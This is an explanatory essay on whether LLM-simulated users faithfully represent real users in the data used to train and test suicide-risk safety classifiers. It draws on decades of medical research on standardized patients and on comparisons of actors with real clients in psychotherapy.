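# How faithfully simulated patients represent real users in AI safety training data

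## Standardized patients, simulated users and safety classifiers

Companies that run AI chatbots use safety classifiers to detect when a user may be in danger. These models, usually much smaller than the chatbot, read conversations and flag messages that show a risk, such as suicidal intent. In December 2025, Anthropic described the classifier it uses for its chatbot Claude. A small model scans conversations as they happen, and when it detects possible suicidal thoughts, a banner points the user to a helpline or a trained professional. In other products, a flag changes the tone of the chatbot's replies or brings in a human reviewer.

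Developers need conversations with people at risk to train a safety classifier and to test it before users depend on it, but they have few that they may use. So they often have a large language model (LLM), the kind of system that underlies chatbots, write the user's side. Whether the classifier then works for real users depends a good deal on how closely the simulated users resemble them.

### From a persona to a training example

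Medicine has relied on a similar substitute for about six decades. *The Association of Standardized Patient Educators (ASPE) Standards of Best Practice (SOBP)* (Lewis, Bohnert and colleagues, 2017) describes a standardized patient (SP) as a person "trained to portray a patient in realistic and repeatable ways". In counselling, the same role is called a "simulated client". *Contextualizing the ASPE standards of best practice* (Wallace, Krebsbach and colleagues, 2026) lists nine other names, including "programmed patients" and "role-players".

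Lewis and colleagues explain that SPs in high-stakes exams behave in a highly repeatable way so that every candidate gets a fair and equal chance. In ordinary teaching, SPs have more freedom to respond to the learner. An exam SP who gives the same performance forty times in a week has done the job well, but those performances contain no information about how forty real patients with the same illness would differ.

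An LLM-simulated user is a language model prompted or trained to write what a user would write. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) lists three uses for such simulators, which are training and evaluating AI assistants, producing dialogue data in bulk, and standing in for human participants in research. The persona is the text describing the user the model should play. It can be anything from one line giving a diagnosis and a severity to a full biography.

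Suppose a developer writes a persona for Martin, 46, who lost his job in the spring, has moderate depression and has begun to think about suicide. He hints at it but changes the subject when asked. One model plays Martin from this description, and another plays the chatbot and sees only what Martin types. Martin opens with "third night no sleep. any tips". The chatbot suggests a fixed bedtime and asks whether something is on his mind. "not really," Martin writes, "been sorting my stuff out. gave my brother my records, he'll get more use out of them." A judge model, a language model that labels conversations in place of a human rater, then marks Martin's first message as safe and his second as a self-harm risk. The second message, the conversation before it and the label make up one training example. The developer then runs Martin again for a different conversation or moves on to the next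 persona. Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) built the training data for a mental-health classifier in a similar way in *MindGuard*.

Everything in that example came from a person's or a model's idea of Martin. The developer decided that he would hint, and the simulating model supplied a well-known warning sign, giving away possessions. A real man in Martin's position might have taken the advice about bedtimes and closed the app.

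The label also depends on what the developer chooses to flag. *Llama Guard* (2023), which introduced an early LLM-based classifier, states that before building one, developers need a taxonomy of risks and guidelines on what to flag within each. These guidelines differ between developers. Anthropic's classifier also flags fictional scenarios centred on suicide, which a developer concerned only with whether the user is currently in danger would count as false alarms.

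### Why developers simulate

Risky conversations make up a tiny share of what chatbots receive. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. An explicit indicator might be a plain statement of wanting to die, and an implicit one might be a remark about being a burden to everyone. The first figure counts users and the second counts messages, and their definitions differ, so neither can be converted into the other. OpenAI says both are initial estimates that may change materially as its definitions and methods develop.

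OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If the October share still held, that came to about 1.35 million people a week. Their messages are hard to find. If 0.05% of messages are risky, a team reading at random would have to go through some two million to collect a thousand risky ones. Filtering with an existing classifier shortens the search, but it returns the kinds of message the classifier already recognizes, and the developer most needs the kinds it misses.

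Privacy also limits access to real conversations. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support, and withheld the transcripts because they contain sensitive disclosures. The audit included only users who had opted in to research, who may differ from those who had not. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, report that participants in a March 2026 workshop wanted a trusted third party to hold such data and give researchers access to it. The primer treats simulating the data of people in crisis as an alternative or a supplement to collecting it.

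Safety classifiers can also be trained on real usage data, as Slingshot AI, the maker of Ash, did for its risk classifier. Slingshot's staff also wrote much of *Beyond Simulations*. But a company can only do this once it has users, and outside researchers usually can't do it at all. People could also be hired to play the users, though a language model can play Martin a thousand times overnight. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026), which argues for LLM versions of SPs, points out that human SPs are costly and slow to recruit and train.

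### Training data and tests

Developers use simulated conversations in two distinct ways. They train safety classifiers on them, and they use them to test an existing classifier or the chatbot itself.

*MindGuard* used its synthetic dialogues for training. Simulated patients are also used for testing, as in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a validation study of the open-source safety evaluation VERA-MH. Language models played ten user profiles, each with a suicide-risk level from none to immediate and a set degree of openness about it. Clinicians rated the resulting 90 conversations with general-purpose chatbots. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) stayed closer to real life by using an LLM to turn 583 mental-health narratives into backstories for synthetic patients, who were at risk of harming themselves, at risk of harming others, or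 safe. The safe patients were included to detect false alarms.

A classifier trained on flawed simulated users may miss kinds of messages that the simulator never produced. Testing on flawed simulated users can make the classifier's score too high or too low. When the same simulator produces both the training and test data, the classifier can score very well despite missing some kinds of real messages, because the test leaves out the same kinds.

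### Counting the errors

Four measures come up again and again in this field, and real counts make them easier to follow. Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians read 600 conversations drawn at random from their 20,000, without seeing what the software had decided, and compared the clinicians' verdicts with those of a judge model looking for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. (The judge was part of the audit; Ash's own classifier is a separate system.)

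| | Clinicians found risk | Clinicians found no risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model flagged | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Judge model did not flag | 0 | 589 | 589 |
| Total | 6 | 594 | 600 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly risky items that the system flags, here 6 of 6, or 100%. With only six risky items, this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 54.1% to 100%). The false positive rate is the share of safe items that the system wrongly flags, here 5 of 594, or 0.84%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged items that are truly risky, here 6 of 11, or 54.5%, so nearly half of the flags were wrong even though the system cleared more than 99% of the safe conversations.

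The reason is that safe conversations outnumbered risky ones by 99 to 1. If *p* is the share of risky items,

PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + false positive rate × (1 − *p*)).

If the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate stay fixed, PPV depends only on *p*. In the test set that Farinhas and colleagues built from psychologists playing patients, 3.7% of messages are unsafe, which would give a PPV of about 82%. At OpenAI's 0.05%, PPV would be under 6%, so roughly one flag in eighteen would be correct. These PPVs are only illustrative, because the judge rated whole conversations and the other two figures count messages. But they show how much a prevalence shift, a change in the share of risky cases between test and use, can change PPV even if the classifier stays the same. OpenAI makes the same point with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly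 accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer sets the threshold above which it counts as a flag. A lower threshold catches more risk but raises more false alarms. In the Ash audit, the judge ran four times on each conversation. Among 10,000 conversations from September 2025, it flagged 576 at least once, but only 258 at least three times. Counting a single flag gave clinicians more false alarms than they could keep reviewing, so for the December batch the team required three flags out of four.

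AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a classifier's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen risky message scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. If two risky messages score 0.9 and 0.4, and three safe ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the risky message scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of messages that are risky, so a classifier with a high AUROC can still have a low PPV if risky messages are rare.

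### Four questions about fidelity

Calling simulated users "realistic" can mean at least four things: that each case looks real, that the cases together cover the range of real cases, that the simulated users react to the other speaker as real people do, or that the cases occur in the right proportions.

According to *The Average Patient* (2026), researchers judge patient simulators mainly by having clinicians rate individual transcripts for plausibility, and otherwise by comparing total symptom scores with population data. Current models can do very well on plausibility. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and Huang (2026) asked people to tell real patients' answers from those of 44 virtual patients played by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The participants did worse than chance at classifying the virtual patients' answers.

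That result leaves the other three questions open. Suppose a developer copies one genuine crisis conversation a thousand times. A clinician who inspects any copy will correctly judge it real, but a classifier trained on the copies would learn from only one person. The copies don't show what that person would have written if the chatbot had answered differently. The training data would also consist entirely of crises, unlike the mix of conversations any chatbot encounters.

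Real people differ widely even within one diagnosis. *The Average Patient* gives the example of two people with equally severe depression, one of whom sleeps badly and has lost interest in things while the other feels worthless and can't concentrate. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, describe two ways a set of simulated users can go wrong. It can include behaviour that real users rarely show, or it can lack behaviour that they do show. Reading single transcripts can sometimes reveal the first problem but not the second. One Ash user did something a persona writer would be unlikely to think of, using a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and colours for the level of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier did not fire, although the chatbot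 interpreted it correctly and gave crisis resources.

Reactions are harder to judge from a transcript, because it shows only one path through the conversation and each step may seem reasonable. In *PSI-Bench*, Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) compared seven LLMs playing depressed patients and found that they moved toward positive feeling too quickly, although a single hopeful message is believable. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), a study of sales conversations, argues that a simulator can match every statistic of how people communicate and still get their decision wrong. Its example is τ-bench, a test for AI agents in which the simulated user ends the conversation only when its assigned goal is met, whereas real customers lose interest and leave. Someone in distress can also leave, so a simulated user who always stays gives the classifier more messages to work with than it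 would get in real use.

Developers often make the proportions of cases in a test set unrealistic on purpose, and with good reason. OpenAI picks its test conversations for their difficulty and warns that the error rates on them don't represent average traffic. A set made up largely of crises can still give a fair estimate of sensitivity if the crises are representative, but it can't give the PPV in use. The mix of safe cases matters too. If the simulated safe users mostly chat about work stress while real ones quote grim lyrics, joke about dying and talk about a friend's suicide, the false positive rate in the test will be too low, even if a psychiatrist would mistake every simulated conversation for a real one.

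## How well standardized patients stand in for real patients

In 1963 Howard Barrows, a neurologist at the University of Southern California, recruited a woman to play "Patty Dugger", a paraplegic patient with multiple sclerosis, for his medical students. According to I.M. Matters' *The role of a lifetime in medical education*, he based the role on a real patient at Los Angeles County Hospital. Some colleagues disliked the idea, and UMass Medical School's *Dr. Howard Barrows, MD Introduces World's 1st Standardized Patient* quotes the comment "Hollywood Invades USC Medical School".

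*The use of simulated patients in medical education* (Cleland, Abe and Rethans, 2009) explains that medical schools used to examine students at the bedside, where one student might get an easy patient and the next a hard one. It cites a scene from the 1954 film *Doctor in the House* in which a helpful patient tells the student the diagnosis. Actors solved this problem because they can play the same patient for every student.

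Barrows later defined an SP as someone coached to simulate a patient "so accurately that the simulation cannot be detected by a skilled clinician". Researchers have tested many times whether clinicians can detect SPs. They have also studied whether SPs stick to their roles, whether clinicians treat them like real patients, and whether SPs reveal more about a clinician's work than medical records do.

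### Making a standardized patient

Barrows based his case on a real patient, but later teams often start from a clinical guideline and ask doctors whether the resulting case is believable. Derkx, Rethans and colleagues wrote seven cases for *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling* (2008), a study of Dutch out-of-hours telephone lines, and a panel of general practitioners judged them realistic. In one, a parent calls to say that a five-year-old boy has just vomited, and asks whether to give him paracetamol. The script lists everything else the caller knows, such as that the boy has vomited three times and has a slight headache, but the caller reveals each fact only when asked about it.

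Scripts vary in how much they leave to the actor. Cleland and colleagues reproduce a script for playing a hairdresser with eczema. The actor learns the symptoms but uses their own age, home and family. In an exam role, the actor rehearses every response. Cleland and colleagues use "standardized" only for this stricter kind of role, though Americans tend to use it for both.

Training varies even more. For a randomised trial at the University of Navarra in Spain, Díez, Franchez and colleagues (*Comparison of real and standardized patients in Degree in Medicine*, 2025) gave experienced SPs one hour of training on the case and on giving feedback. Zabar, Hanley and colleagues (*Unannounced standardized patients*, 2014) trained actors for four hours on the portrayal and three on the checklist they would fill in about the clinic, then sent each actor on a practice visit to a senior doctor. For a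 study of tuberculosis care in Pakistan, Zhao, Gillani and colleagues (*Using Unannounced Standardized Patients to Assess the Quality of Tuberculosis Care*, 2025) trained 32 members of the public over two months and kept 23.

Standardized patients can't produce a heart murmur or pneumonia on request, although Barrows listed more than 50 physical findings that a trained person could imitate. To imitate a collapsed lung, for example, the actor stops breathing whenever the stethoscope reaches the affected side. The Pakistani actors had no similar way to imitate tuberculosis, and Zhao and colleagues concede that the actors' clear-sounding chests may have misled some of the doctors.

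### How often clinicians spot the actor

The strictest version of Barrows's test uses unannounced SPs, who visit clinicians at work without the clinicians knowing which patient is the actor. Published detection rates are mostly low. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* (Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues, 2009) reviewed studies that compared direct and indirect measures of what clinicians do. Three of the reports it found gave a detection rate for SPs, 3% in each. But the three seem to cover the same set of visits, because each describes 160 consultations and 20 randomly chosen primary-care physicians at two clinics. The 3% is therefore about five detected visits.

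Other studies have found both lower and higher detection rates. Cleland and colleagues cite a 1997 paper by Beullens and colleagues in which the share of physicians who detected an SP ranged from 0 to 18% across studies. They also describe a study of rheumatology clinics where SPs carried fake X-rays and laboratory results, and doctors identified them in only 1% of visits. Authentic-looking paperwork makes detection less likely, as does a long gap between the doctor's consent and the SP's visit.

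At the clinic where Zabar and colleagues worked, about 22% of the residents (doctors in specialist training) reported detecting a standardized patient, while none of the medical assistants did. Most of those residents realized it after the visit, often by talking to one another, so their detection rate partly reflects what they told each other, not just how convincing the actors were during the visit.

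Researchers also count detections in very different ways. In a separate survey before their main study, Zhao and colleagues told 44 doctors that someone posing as a patient would visit within two months, and asked them to note the name and date of anyone they suspected. The lead investigator went back to ask three to four weeks after the visits. The doctors had detected the actor in six visits (3.6%). Four of the six involved the same case, a patient whose tuberculosis had seemed to clear up after treatment a year earlier and who now had a cough again. Doctors detected 10.5% of visits with that case and none with the simplest case, a plain cough and fever. A longer story may give doctors more to find odd, but six detections are too few to be sure.

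After a year of calls, Derkx and colleagues wrote to the 17 telephone centres and asked whether they had noticed any standardized patients. None reported noticing any. This check was careful by the standards of the field, but it could have missed some suspicions. The researchers had placed only 21 calls to each centre, while Dutch centres took 3.3 million calls in 2005, or roughly 31,000 each. A call handler who had suspected a caller might have forgotten by the time the letter arrived, or might never have seen it.

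Song, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, sent standardized patients to 594 Chinese doctors who consult patients online by text and pictures. This is the medical setting that most resembles a chatbot conversation, so it would be especially useful to know how often the doctors detected the standardized patients. The researchers reported a detection rate of zero because no doctor voiced a suspicion, but a doctor who had one could have answered the question without mentioning it.

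Even a carefully collected detection rate can't show on its own whether doctors can tell actors from patients. A doctor who never suspects anybody will detect no actors, however bad the acting. Researchers also need the false positive rate, which is how often doctors suspect real patients. Zhao and colleagues counted only the correct identifications.

The Navarra trial avoids this problem because it included real patients. Díez and colleagues randomly assigned 107 medical students to workshops with either a real patient or an SP, didn't tell them which, and asked them to guess afterwards. Of the students who had met a real patient, 72.2% guessed that the patient was real, as did 71.7% of those who had met an SP. The students' guesses therefore didn't distinguish SPs from real patients.

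An outside doctor with expertise in simulation watched the recordings, also without being told which patient was real, and identified the real patient correctly in all three year groups. The trial had only one real patient and one SP in each year, which is too few to rule out luck. Still, the one expert in the trial did better than the students, which is relevant because Barrows's definition mentions a *skilled* clinician.

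Explaining their judgments in focus groups, the students said that real patients go off on tangents. One final-year student was sure that one patient was real because the patient had spent nearly half the consultation talking about her daily life, as patients did on the wards. Students expected an actor to stick to a script and seem lost if asked something outside it, such as whether they used to ski.

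### Whether the portrayal stays the same

An SP can seem real to every doctor and still play the case incorrectly. If one candidate's SP mentions chest pain and the next candidate's forgets to, both may seem real, but the exam is unfair. *Reliability in Healthcare Simulation Setting* (Yauger, Konopasky and Battista, 2020) collects the terms researchers use for how correctly and consistently SPs play a case. Accuracy is the "proportion of essential clinical features presented correctly in each encounter", so an SP who gets nine of ten essential features right is 90% accurate. Reproducibility means that one SP performs consistently from one student to the next, and replicability means that several SPs perform the same role alike.

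There seems to be much less published evidence on how reliably standardized patients (SPs) play their roles than the importance of the question would suggest. Yauger and colleagues examined 50 articles on healthcare simulation and found only six that explicitly discussed the simulation's reliability. Those six attributed errors to factors such as long sessions, inconsistent training, and asking an SP to play the patient and score the student at the same time. Cleland and colleagues cite a more reassuring finding, from a 1990 paper by van der Vleuten and Swanson, that several people can learn to play the same patient with relatively little measurement error. But they also criticize studies for often describing SP training in too little detail for others to repeat the work. *A systematic review of the use of unannounced standardized patients* (2025) still calls for fuller descriptions of quality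 and fidelity.

Derkx and colleagues approached reliability from the other end, by asking how stable the resulting scores were. They scored each call on its quality and split the variation in the scores into parts: differences between centres, differences between cases, centres doing better on some cases than on others, and differences between repeated calls with the same case. They then calculated a generalisability coefficient, the share of the total variation that comes from real differences between centres:

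generalisability coefficient = variance between centres / total variance.

With seven cases and three calls per case, reliability was 0.9, which the researchers describe as high enough even for high-stakes exams. Differences in scores between centres were therefore mostly due to the centres themselves, and only to a small extent to variation in an actor's performance or which call handler answered. This is good evidence that standardized patients can measure a service consistently. However, the figure doesn't separate the actors' inconsistency from the call handlers', and it would still be 0.9 if every actor made the same mistake every time.

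An anecdote in I.M. Matters illustrates another limitation of the usual definition of accuracy. An SP was playing a woman in her fifties with newly developed diabetes who was having trouble sleeping and had begun getting up at night to use the bathroom. The script said that she had been widowed for two years and was just starting to date. The SP added that she was seeing a much younger man and having the time of her life. A bright student might well respond by taking a sexual history, and this student never got to show what they knew about diabetes.

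The standardized patient in that performance may have gotten every essential feature of the case right, but spoiled it by adding a remark about dating a younger man. The remark was believable, since widows in their fifties do date younger men and mention it to doctors. It was an error for an examiner, but would have been one of the more useful lines in the consultation for anyone collecting what patients say.

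### Whether clinicians treat actors as they treat patients

SPs mostly serve to measure or train clinicians, so it matters whether clinicians behave the same way with them as with real patients. Cleland and colleagues report that Norman and colleagues tested this in 1982 by having residents see real patients and SPs with the same problem, and that the residents' performance didn't differ significantly. This is encouraging, but a study can miss a real difference if it is too small, and Cleland and colleagues said they knew of no rigorous study, such as a randomised trial, that compared the performance of SPs with that of real patients.

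In their example of a weaker comparison, students interviewed either a real patient with alcohol problems or a professional actor, then filled in a six-item questionnaire. The only difference between the groups was that students who met the actor rated the session as more helpful for their interviewing skills. But the actor had stepped out of role afterwards to tell them how the interview had felt, and this feedback may explain the higher rating.

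In the randomised Navarra trial, 92 students took a knowledge test after a workshop with either a real patient or an SP. Those who had a real patient scored an average of 6.6 and those who had an SP scored 6.8, a difference well within chance. The two groups also rated their sessions similarly, at 8.7 and 9.0 out of 10. However, only one student in each workshop of about ten went in to see the patient, while the rest watched on a monitor next door. The trial therefore mostly compares *watching* a consultation with a real patient and watching one with an SP. It also used only three real patients and three actors, so a different three might have given a different result, however many students watched.

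*Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality* (Aung, Montagu and colleagues, 2012) compared how the same clinicians assessed a real patient and a simulated one. An observer in rural Myanmar watched 20 private practitioners assess a real child with a fever. One to five days later, the observer returned with an actor playing a mother and a life-size doll playing her five-year-old son. The practitioners knew the second visit was a test. Their average total scores were close, at 46.8 out of 61 with the real child and 45.5 with the doll.

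Scores on separate items differed more than the total score. On questions about malaria medicines the child had already taken, and any bad reactions to them, the practitioners averaged 1.55 out of 5 with real children and 0.3 with the doll. They were also much less likely to check for trouble breathing with the doll, which didn't breathe, but they asked about black urine, a sign of severe malaria, more often with the doll. Some of these gaps may come from differences between the children, because each practitioner saw a different one, but total scores can still be almost the same when practitioners ask about different things.

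Aung and colleagues also checked whether each practitioner behaved consistently across the two visits. Raw agreement on general history taking was 91.9%, which sounds excellent. However, almost everyone asks how long a fever has lasted, so two consultations will agree on most items whoever conducts them. The kappa statistic corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

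Chance alone would produce 92.75% agreement here, so kappa is (0.9188 − 0.9275) / (1 − 0.9275), or −0.12, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. A practitioner's history taking with the real child therefore did not predict their history taking with the doll. The doll worked worst for this part of the consultation and best for physical procedures, where agreement was moderate for vital signs (kappa 0.41) and perfect for using the malaria test kit.

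The practitioners' knowledge that they were being tested probably contributed, and students in the Navarra focus groups described the same effect. They said they took more care with patients they believed were real. They found sensitive topics such as drug use or sexual habits easier to raise with a known actor, because these became another item on the checklist. One fifth-year student said it was easier to ask a simulated patient about suicide risk. An examiner who watches students ask an actor about suicide may therefore overestimate how readily they will ask a real patient.

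Unannounced SPs remove this problem as long as they stay undetected. Cleland and colleagues cite a 2007 review by Rethans and colleagues that found more than 21 research projects using them, mostly in primary care. The clinician believes the patient is real, and so behaves as they ordinarily would toward a patient who presents that way. The evidence for this comes more from detection rates, which have the weaknesses described above, than from side-by-side comparisons with real patients.

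### Charts and written cases

Sending actors into clinics is expensive, so researchers wanted to know whether they could use a cheaper method, such as reading the clinician's notes (the chart) or giving the clinician a vignette, a written case with questions about what they would do. Hrisos and colleagues found 15 reports that compared such measures with direct observation, six of which used standardized patients as the direct measure.

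In one of these studies, charts recorded only 70% of the necessary actions that SPs had reported. Hrisos and colleagues also give three pairs of overall scores, and the charts scored lower each time: 65.6% against 76.2% from the SPs, 54.0% against 68.0%, and 45.8% against 61.7%. Most of what a doctor asks, unlike a laboratory test, leaves no paperwork. In a 1994 study by Rethans and colleagues, charts and SP reports agreed best on laboratory tests (a correlation of 0.75) and hardly at all on history taking (0.17).

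Vignettes have a different weakness, since people tend to describe themselves at their best. A 1980 study compared what 30 Canadian pharmacists wrote about a case with what they did when an SP came to the counter. By the review's calculation, the written answers showed only 33% of the cases where a pharmacist failed to do something essential for the SP, and only 30% of the cases where a pharmacist did something they should never do. The vignettes were good at showing what the pharmacists knew they should do.

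In *Simulated patients in general practice* (1987), Rethans and van Boven sent three SPs with symptoms of a urinary tract infection to 48 general practitioners, who dealt with the same case on paper two months later. According to Hrisos and colleagues, the overall scores didn't differ significantly, but the scores for obligatory, intermediate and superfluous actions each did. As with the doll in Myanmar, comparing only the overall scores would have missed differences in what the doctors did.

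The 2000 study by Peabody and colleagues is probably the best-known comparison of all three methods. It is one of the reports based on 20 physicians and 160 visits. SPs presented simple and complex versions of four conditions, including diabetes and low back pain. The researchers reviewed the charts from those visits and had the same physicians complete matching vignettes several weeks later. Hrisos and colleagues list the difference between the methods' average scores as highly significant, but they criticize this way of analysing the data. Two methods can have the same average score yet disagree about most individual doctors, and they can correlate highly even if one always scores 20 points too low. Hrisos and colleagues considered the statistics appropriate in only four of the 15 reports.

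All of these comparisons also depend on the SP's account being correct. They measure how far charts and vignettes fall short of what an SP reported, but they can't show where the SP was wrong or whether a real patient would have prompted the doctor to act differently. Recordings can also be incomplete. In one study in the review, video captured a median of 48% of the consultations' content.

### Fair cases and representative cases

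The medical evidence gives fairly good support for one use of SPs, measuring how a clinician handles a fixed case. Clinicians usually don't notice that the patient is an actor, the scores can be stable, and SPs pick up things that charts and vignettes miss.

The Dutch telephone study best demonstrates the value of fixed cases. Six of its seven cases came in pairs that differed in one answer. In one pair, a parent calls about a vomiting child. In the first version, nothing else has happened, and the child can stay at home. In the second, if the call handler asks about a head injury, the parent remembers that the boy fell that afternoon and has a swelling on the back of his head, so he needs to be seen that evening. Call handlers gave the right advice in 96% of calls about the first child and 2% of calls about the second. Most of them were telling every parent to keep the child at home, so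 the 96% alone would have overstated their skill. Ordinary calls would not have shown this so clearly, because no two real callers differ in exactly one fact.

However, the study's headline result, that call handlers gave appropriate advice in 58% of calls, depends on the mix of cases. Four of the seven callers could safely stay at home, and call handlers gave them the right advice 96.5% of the time on average. The other three needed to be seen, and they got the right advice about 9% of the time. If only one in 20 real callers with these complaints had the dangerous detail, the same call handlers, behaving the same way, would be right in about 92% of calls. The 58% is a fair score on these seven cases, but it doesn't estimate how often real callers get the right advice. Derkx and colleagues had no reason to match the real mix, and they knowingly included a case that some of their panel thought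 quite uncommon, a nosebleed with bruising, because missing it could be fatal.

The sampling in these studies reflects the same priorities. The researchers worked hard to find a representative set of clinicians but sent them all the same few standardized patients.

| Study | Clinicians | How the researchers chose them | Patient cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Private doctors in four Pakistani cities, 3,321 visits | Listed doctors street by street | 4 |
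| Song and colleagues | 594 online doctors from six Chinese provincial capitals | In proportion to each city's population | 2 |
| Derkx and colleagues | 17 Dutch telephone centres, 357 calls | At random, balanced by provincial population | 7 |
| Zabar and colleagues | 11 care teams at one US clinic, 60 visits | Scheduled each resident to see four SPs | 4 |

This is the right design for their question, because patients should be as alike as possible when the aim is to compare doctors. Zabar and colleagues write that when the aim is to assess a clinic, differences between patients are "noise", which a standardized case removes. They add that interviews with real patients have the opposite strength, because those patients can represent the population the clinic serves.

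Standardized patient programmes could manage without representative cases because clinicians had other ways of learning what patients are like. The Navarra students who thought that real patients wander off the subject had learned this on hospital wards before the simulation. Nobody expected three actors to teach them the full range of illness. A safety classifier trained only on simulated users has no data from real users to make up for what the simulations leave out.

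## What real clients do that simulated clients often do not

A therapist relies almost entirely on what the client says and how they say it, so psychotherapy is the closest human parallel to a chatbot conversation and a good place to look for behaviour that simulated clients leave out. Researchers have mostly scored the same clinicians with actors and with real clients, or shown judges recordings of both. Both methods are indirect because they measure the clinician's skill or the judge's impression instead of what the client said.

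### The same clinicians with actors and with clients

Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling for people who are unsure about making a change, such as drinking less. The counsellor tries to draw out the client's own reasons for changing, and trained coders can score how well the counsellor does this from a recording. In *Evaluating Therapist Adherence in Motivational Interviewing* (2014), Imel and colleagues compared therapists' scores with real clients to their scores with actors playing clients (standardized patients). Bard, Forsberg and colleagues, in *Clinician motivational interviewing skills in 'simulated' and 'real-life' consultations differ* (2023), report that the average correlation in that study was 0.4, with values from 0.04 to 0.75. Another study they cite found correlations of only 0.05 to 0.27. At a correlation of 0.4, scores with actors account for about 16% of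 the variation in scores with clients (0.4² = 0.16).

Measurement noise probably explains part of this. Even if a therapist's underlying skill were identical in both settings, the correlation between two imperfect measures has a ceiling:

highest expected correlation = √(reliability with actors × reliability with clients).

If the reliabilities of the two measures were 0.8 and 0.5, for example, the highest correlation we could expect between them would be √0.4, or about 0.63. So a correlation of 0.4 doesn't mean that therapists behave completely differently with real clients.

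Imel and colleagues also found that a therapist's scores varied much less from one standardized patient (SP) to the next than from one real client to the next. Presumably, some real clients make a therapist look good and others make the same therapist look clumsy, whereas actors playing a fixed role give every therapist much the same conversation.

Bard and colleagues made a similar comparison with 36 Swedish vets who advise dairy farmers. The setting is unusual, but the vets were also trying to get someone to change a routine. Each vet took three telephone calls from actors playing roles such as a caretaker of calves with diarrhoea, and also recorded consultations with real clients on farms. Coders who didn't know anyone's identity rated the vets from 1 to 5. The vets scored significantly lower with real clients on empathy, partnership and encouraging the client to talk about change. To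 sort the vets into useful groups, the researchers had to use a lower threshold for real clients. To count as moderately skilled, a vet had to score above 3 for encouraging talk of change with actors, but only above 2 with farmers.

However, the vets ranked similarly in both settings. Those in the top group drew more talk of change from real farmers than untrained vets did, whichever setting the scores came from. Sessions with actors can therefore identify the more skilled vets even when they overstate everyone's skill.

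Some of the gap may come from the difference between a telephone call and a farm visit. The actors' instructions could also have contributed, because Bard and colleagues told them to start out ambivalent about the change, the state motivational interviewing was designed for. A real farmer may already have made up his mind or have no intention of changing anything. But the researchers didn't analyse what the actors said, so we can't tell from the study how far their behaviour differed from the farmers'.

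### Telling actors from psychiatric patients

*The authenticity of simulated patients in psychotherapy training and research* (Ay-Bryson, 2021) describes a 2012 study by Wündrich and colleagues in which experienced psychiatrists labelled each person they had seen as a simulated patient (SP), a real patient or "unsure". The SPs were actors who had trained for about four hours. The psychiatrists did not identify the actors as SPs in 70 of 114 judgements (61%), although some of those 70 may have been "unsure" answers. A conference abstract, *Communication skills training in Psychiatry and Portraying psychiatric diseases* (2009), appears to describe the plan for the same study, with six videos of SPs and six of real patients, matched as closely as possible.

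Most of the actors escaped detection, but the psychiatrists rated them as less authentic than the patients, their cases as more typical, and their symptoms as more obvious to students. The actors got the well-known signs right but missed some of the subtler ones. The psychiatrists commented on gestures that were too quick for depression and on too little formal thought disorder, the disorganized thinking that shows in some patients' speech.

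In an older pilot study, *The Challenge of Empathy* (Krahn, Bostwick and Sutor, 2002), students and psychiatric faculty interviewed SPs and actual psychiatric patients without being told which were which. The faculty had no strong view at the start of the course but strongly preferred actual patients by the end. According to Ay-Bryson, the students identified the SPs correctly most of the time, and 91% of those who believed they were talking to an SP felt less empathy. Believing that someone is pretending could itself reduce empathy, so this doesn't prove the acting was at fault.

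Ay-Bryson's own pilot study found no difference between actors and real patients. Twenty-eight raters, nearly all psychotherapy trainees, watched six five-minute clips, four of actors with 12 hours of training and two of patients with depression.

| | Actors | Real patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average authenticity (0 to 3) | 2.10 | 2.01 |
| Average estimated chance of being a real patient | 51% | 55% |
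| Average estimated impairment | 50% | 46% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The trainees rated an actor the most authentic of the six people and a real patient the least authentic.

The study included only two real patients, so its null result is weak evidence that no difference exists. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in authenticity ran from 0.75 standard deviations in the actors' favour to 0.33 in the patients' favour. The researchers recommend repeating the comparison with larger samples and an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore. They had also looked for real patients who resembled the actors, with mild depression, a similar background and a willingness to be filmed, and such patients are probably among the easiest to imitate.

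The rating scale may have helped the actors too. Ay, Weck and Kühne (2019), in *Authenticity of patient demonstrations*, ask raters whether the person describes "disorder-specific symptoms appropriately" and behaves appropriately for the disorder. Ay-Bryson accepts that raters need some picture of a typical patient to answer. A depressed man who makes jokes and mostly complains about his landlord could therefore score lower than an actor who has just studied the diagnostic criteria.

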